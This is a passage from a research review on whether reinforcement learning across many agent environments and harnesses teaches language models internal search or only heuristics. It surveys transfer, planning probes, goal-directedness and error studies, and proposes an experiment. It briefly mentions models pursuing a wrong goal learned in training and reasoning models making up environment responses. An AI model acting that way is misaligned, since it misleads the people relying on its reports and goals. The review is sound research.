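Developers can also vary an agent's *harness*, the software that connects the model to its environment. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, made three versions of each of five components: the instructions, the tools, the format of the tools' output, the way the harness stores earlier steps, and the working procedure. These give 3⁵, or 243, harnesses for the same tasks. One version gives the tools meaningless names and adds tools that do nothing, so an agent cannot rely on familiar names.

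Bai and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with 18 of the harnesses. They balanced the set so that any two versions of different components appeared together in exactly two harnesses. They then tested the models on 18 combinations absent from training. On the main test, a 4-billion-weight model scored 37.3 after training with one harness, 47.9 with 18 random harnesses and 52.8 with the balanced 18. Training with the balanced set also raised the model's score in Claude Code, a commercial harness not used in training, from 39.0 to 45.4.

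Training with all 243 harnesses worked less well than training with the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the test combinations. Total training was the same, so the model practiced much less with each harness. More variety did not always help with the collections of environments either.

The tasks never changed, so the model didn't need a new way to solve them. It could improve just by learning to read tool descriptions and ignore irrelevant output. This policy is more general than one tied to particular names, but it can consist entirely of heuristics.

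### Where transfer fails

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested transfer between five very different environments. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, and TextCraft involves making items from the game Minecraft. In ALFWorld an agent does household tasks, and in BabyAI it moves around a simple grid. The researchers trained a model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

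| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment raised the score there by an average of 41 points, but by only 3.4 points in the others. A general ability to plan should have carried over better.

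Transfer often succeeds or fails for specific reasons. SearchQA training helped in WebShop because both involve searching for information. The untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one picked out the important details. BabyAI training cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, which WebShop doesn't, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list.

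Transfer to ALFWorld was difficult, partly because it answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent little help in working out its rules. The agent trained in ALFWorld also had trouble in other environments. In one SearchQA example, it kept repeating almost the same query and getting the same results.

Xi and colleagues then trained models in several environments, one after another. The models usually learned the new environment without forgetting the old one. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, the model scored 86.3 in WebShop and 82.5 in TextCraft, about as well as models trained in either environment alone. Good performance in many environments therefore doesn't require a common method, since a network may be able to store a separate policy for each. Even training in all five would put little pressure on such a network to replace those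 policies with search.

Agents transfer much better when only the facts change. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about a fictional world. They did about as well in two new worlds that shared no facts with the training data, one the same size and one ten times larger. The Qwen2.5 agents also sent more queries to a source of information when a question involved more steps, but an agent can follow a chain of facts one query at a time without comparing alternative plans.

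### What AI companies have published

Staff at ByteDance contributed to Agent-World, Apple researchers ran the study of 849 models, and Meta's research laboratory contributed to the comparison of programming problems.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a still larger set of environments, based on Alibaba's Qwen models. A language model acts as the environment, responding to an agent's actions as real software might. It simulated about 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. Reinforcement learning in these simulations raised agents' scores by 4.3 and 7.1 points on two tests of similar assistants.

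Deliberately disturbing the simulations produced larger gains on two other tests, of 12.3 and 16.3 points, far more than undisturbed simulation achieved. The disturbances expose weaknesses that real environments rarely reveal. A disturbance that makes the usual procedure fail can force an agent to respond differently, so a few well-chosen disturbances may add more to N than many ordinary environments.

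These are research experiments, mostly on fairly small models. They show that training in thousands of environments is now practical, but not how many environments the companies use to train their main products.

### What rising scores could mean

The curve that Dong and colleagues found would flatten early if later environments mostly repeated the structure of earlier ones. Suppose that environments belong to 200 equally common families and that one policy is enough for each family. After training in *n* randomly chosen environments, the expected number of families encountered is

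200 × (1 − (199/200)ⁿ)

This gives about 10 families after 10 environments, 79 after 100, 184 after 500 and 200 after 1,978. The last step nearly quadruples the number of environments but adds only 9 per cent more families.

The figure of 200 is only an illustration, but there is good reason to expect repetition in Agent-World. All its environments consist of a database and tools, so the same routine of finding a record, changing it and checking the result could work in many of them. The curve could also flatten for reasons unrelated to N. An 8-billion-parameter model may run out of capacity, or the four test domains may depend on skills that the first few hundred environments already teach.

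The rising part of the curve is just as ambiguous, because an agent can earn the same score in different ways. Suppose an agent encounters the recycle bin for the first time and frees the disk space. It may be following a heuristic, such as "if the free space hasn't changed, look for another tool". It may have inferred the new rule from the unchanged free space and then taken the obvious next step. Or it may have considered several ways to free space, predicted the result of each and chosen the best, which would be search.

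The experiments described here judge agents only by their scores and behaviour. Bai and colleagues came closest to studying how their agents worked. They had GPT-5.4 grade complete attempts, and found that varied harnesses improved agents most at keeping track of their progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors. Either search or better habits could have contributed to these improvements.

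Some of the results that Xi and colleagues report fit stored routines better than search. After training on the easier BabyAI tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 4.2 turns per task, down from 10.8, and wrote 161 tokens, down from 625. An agent that had learned to compare options in writing would probably have written more. Across all the environments, more than a tenth of failures involved agents that were too confident in an assumption to check it. But a good routine may be enough in a simple grid, so the same kind of training could still teach a model to search to solve a Sudoku.

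## What broader agentic training should change inside models

Training in more environments could raise an agent's scores in at least four ways:

- *Elicitation*: pretraining has already built a general ability to search, and reinforcement learning teaches the model when to use it.
- *New search*: pretraining built no such ability, but closed-loop training does.
- *Wider heuristics*: training adds heuristics that cover more situations, and the model still never compares options.
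- *Written search*: the model searches in its written reasoning, and the computation within each forward pass hardly changes.

Suppose one copy of a model trains in 20 environments and another in 2,000, and both then face an online shop where an item's price rises each time the agent looks at it. If training only elicits a planning ability that came from pretraining, the first copy should do nearly as well as the second. If training builds new search inside the model, the second should do much better, even if it never met such a rule in training. If training only widens the model's heuristics, the second should do better only if some of its environments had a similar rule. If the model searches by writing out its reasoning, either copy might cope, provided it can write before it acts.

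| Explanation | Transfer to new rules | Score without written reasoning | Causal evidence of internal plans | Consistency of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Good after a few environments; more add little | Rises, but steering the base model has a similar effect | Already present in the base model | High for the goal in the prompt |
| New search | Keeps improving as environments multiply | Rises well above the steered base model | Appears during training | High, even for a wrong goal learned in training |
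| Wider heuristics | Good near familiar rules, poor elsewhere | Rises in familiar situations | Weak or absent | Varies between environments |
| Written search | Good if the model can write | Stays near the base model's score | Plans are in the text, and editing them changes the actions | Depends on the goal the model writes down |

More than one explanation could be true of the same model. For example, pretraining may have taught it to write out a search, and reinforcement learning may make it do so more often.

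### Planning learned from Sokoban

The clearest evidence that closed-loop training can build search comes from a small network that plays Sokoban. In this game, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained on 8 × 8 grids with four boxes. Its training was *model-free*, meaning its developers gave it neither a model of what its moves would do nor a search procedure. The network's memory has a place for each square of the grid, and the network updates this memory three times before every move.

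Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this network would consist of facts about individual squares. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better when given the network's memory than when given the puzzle itself. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

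The arrows also showed plans developing. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one proved to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate and it solved levels it otherwise failed. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time as it began to form plans.

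Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans controlled the agent's moves by building levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the agent's memory to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never use and to point it toward the start of the long route. Making these changes in the network's last layer caused the agent to walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively.

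This is stronger evidence of search than the experiments on rhymes or chess, because the plans cover many moves and the network visibly revises them. The evidence that the network evaluates alternatives comes mainly from examples in which a better plan replaced a worse one, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network follows its plans.

Like mazes, Sokoban is close to the ideal case for the diversity argument, because each level needs its own solution but the rules never change. The study therefore shows that closed-loop training can produce search in one varied environment, but it doesn't test the effect of adding environments with new rules.

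A language model may not develop in the same way as the Sokoban network. That network can return to an unfinished plan and improve it with the same layers, whereas a transformer can send a later layer's result back to an earlier one only by writing a token. Extra thinking time for a language model usually means more text, so reinforcement learning may improve its written reasoning rather than its internal planning. Sokoban's grid also gives each part of a plan an obvious place in the network's memory, and most software tasks have no equivalent. Finally, the Sokoban network had no pretraining, while a language model starts with many heuristics that may already earn some reward.

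Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network, so planning may not require using the same layers repeatedly. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Most studies that look inside language models before and after reinforcement learning support elicitation, though they use small models and simple tasks. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics and used one fixed set of features to describe its activations at 13 points in training. The changes were small and concentrated in the late layers, and they mostly affected formatting features, such as those for the start of a new step or the edge of a formula.

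The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations. The model's score for correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, about the same as the 17.5 per cent it reached through reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so short training had mainly taught the model to format its answers correctly. But a further 2,000 training steps improved its reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

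Findings on tool use are similar. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-weight model with a version trained to call tools. Strengthening a single feature in the trained version raised the share of prompts on which the model named an available tool by 65 percentage points. But the test needed only one call, and the most distinctive features mainly detected the format of a tool call, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to plan with tools.

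According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), adding one trained vector to a model's activations at a single layer can often recover a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. One vector is too small to encode a search procedure, so any reasoning it improves must depend largely on mechanisms the model already had.

Elicitation can still build new connections inside a model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identifies a direction in a base model's activations that is linked to backtracking. Adding this direction to a reasoning model's activations makes it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's does not. Pretraining had therefore supplied the representation, and later training connected it to the behaviour.

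The number of weights that change is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights in ten models. But 5 per cent of an 8-billion-weight model is 400 million weights, nearly four times as many as in the chess network that looks ahead. The changes were also spread across almost all parts of the models, so they could have altered the models' behaviour a great deal.

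The best sign of something new comes from *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to choose tools from plain-language descriptions. When the reward depended on the final outcome, the model's choices resembled those of dynamic programming, which finds the best action by working backward from everything that could happen later. When the reward covered only one step, its choices resembled those of a rule that looks only one observation ahead. In related experiments without language, different rewards led to different decisions, although the networks' activations contained about equally accurate information about the task.

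The reward therefore seems to have changed how the models used their information more than what information they had. The diversity argument depends on closed-loop training having this effect, since a reward for the final outcome makes distant consequences matter. However, comparing the models' choices with those of dynamic programming cannot rule out that the models imitate those choices without running the algorithm.

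Other evidence supports written search. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that a model trained to predict how environments respond went on to use such predictions when it acted as an agent. While repairing a mail server, it worked out in its reasoning that one change would fail because the server rejects unknown recipients before it determines where to send their mail, so it changed a different setting. On a set of terminal tasks, training raised the accuracy of such predictions from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent. Rejecting an option because of its predicted outcome is a step in a search, but here that step took place in the text, and the model could already predict most outcomes before the training.

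### Goal-directedness and inconsistent errors

Consistency of goals can be tested through behaviour alone. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define a model's goal-directedness as its propensity to use the abilities it has toward a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score)

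The achievable score is what the model would earn if it fully used its abilities. The researchers estimate it by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10 per cent. Suppose random choices give an average of 15 cm, and the model could reach 17.2 cm if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. If its towers average 16.1 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.5.

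Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in early 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

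Broader agentic training could draw out abilities that models already have, since these results show that models do not always use them. The results are much weaker evidence about search, because a heuristic such as "measure every block ten times" would also raise the score. The models tested are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses. The test also measures how far models pursue the goal in the prompt, so it would miss a different goal that a model had acquired in training.

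A model that searches effectively for the wrong thing should make errors that point the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task repeatedly and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 7, its mean squared error is 9, all from bias. If it outputs 4 half the time and 10 the other half, the average is still 7, but the mean squared error is 18, half from bias and half from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

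On science questions and programming tasks, models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they made fewer errors, but those errors were about as incoherent or more so.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That is a reasonable reading of the tasks they studied, but the scoring on those tasks closely matched what the researchers wanted, so the models had little chance to learn a different goal from training. The researchers expect bias, meaning consistent error, to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. Inconsistent errors are also not good evidence against search, because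 a model that explores different options on each attempt can reach different wrong answers. A single bad heuristic would give the same wrong answer every time.

Researchers trained transformers to imitate an optimizer stepping toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers got closer to the target, but a larger share of their remaining error was random. They seemed to learn the target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. However, this training used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each step from the optimizer's earlier steps instead of its own. Closed-loop training gives a model practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which might make its errors more consistent.

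### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the number of environments and then test for search inside the models. It would start from one base model and use the same amount of computation to train each of four copies:

| Copy | Environments | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | Reinforcement learning |
| Broad | 2,000 with different rules | Reinforcement learning |
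| Disguised | The narrow copy's 20, with 2,000 sets of names and layouts | Reinforcement learning |
| Imitating | The broad copy's 2,000 | Teacher-forced imitation of successful attempts |

The disguised copy would show whether superficial variety is enough, and the imitating copy whether the model has to act for itself. Every environment should include a range of easy to hard problems that shortcuts cannot solve, because small transformers learned to search only under those conditions.

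The copies would probably end up with different scores, and a stronger model might differ internally simply because it is stronger. Researchers should therefore save checkpoints of each copy throughout training and compare those with equal scores on new tasks. Even then, one agent might do well by getting into easier situations and another by handling hard ones better. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) separates these possibilities by handing a task from one version of a model to another partway through. In this experiment, the narrow copy could take the first ten steps, and every copy would then continue from the same point.

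In the main test, researchers would check whether the model compares options internally. Suppose an agent has to free disk space without writing any reasoning, and can delete old logs, compress a folder or remove a program. Researchers would look for internal predictions of how much space each option frees, then edit them. If the agent searches, lowering the prediction for its first choice should make it switch to the second best, and raising the prediction for the worst option should make it choose that option. If the prompt instead asks for the quickest method, the agent's predictions of time should determine its choice. The same mechanism should also work in environments with unfamiliar rules. Otherwise, it may be only a narrow routine for managing disks.

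If these edits worked in the base model too, elicitation would be the best explanation. If they worked only in the broad copy, that would be strong evidence that varied closed-loop training had built search. If they worked in the imitating copy as well, diversity would matter even without control. If only edits to written reasoning changed the agent's choices, the search would be happening in that text.

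A model whose written reasoning is suppressed may do badly merely because it has never had to work without it, so some copies should train without written reasoning from the start. It would also help to look for plans before the model writes anything. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes for an agent's beliefs and multi-step plans both before and after it reasons.

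*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes a further test of elicitation. The base model writes the text, while signals from the trained model determine when to steer it toward behaviours such as checking its work. If this combination performed as well as the broad copy on unfamiliar rules, training would mainly have taught the model when to use abilities it already had.

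### Limits of current tools

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, feature-finding methods and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods detected apparent social emotion in a dead fish. The experiment would therefore need to repeat every test on networks with random weights and compare its edits with random edits of the same size. The second control matters because random edits to the first layer of the Sokoban network sent the agent the long way in about a third of attempts.

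A representation can also be real but have no effect on behaviour. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model has different representations for text it is writing and text by another model. Many of the representations in that study were easy to decode, but changing them had no effect.

The opposite mistake, concluding that a model doesn't search when it does, is harder to guard against. Bush and colleagues found plans because they correctly guessed what form the plans would take, and a grid allows only a few natural guesses. Nobody knows what a plan to repair a mail server would look like in a language model's activations. If the edits to predicted disk space failed, the model might not search, or the researchers might have edited the wrong thing. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a method that places the features of a base model and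 a trained one in a shared list, which could help researchers find candidates to edit. But the method only identifies features, while a search procedure depends on how features interact over many steps.

The largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious about such questions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole mechanisms to problems of more immediate practical use. Lindsey (2026) explained a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now concentrates on safety work that should be useful within 18 months, including tools that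 translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools may show that a model is considering a plan, but a short description would not establish that the model compared that plan with others.

One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. Search is therefore less likely to remain entirely in the text that models write, although better heuristics could also explain the improvement.
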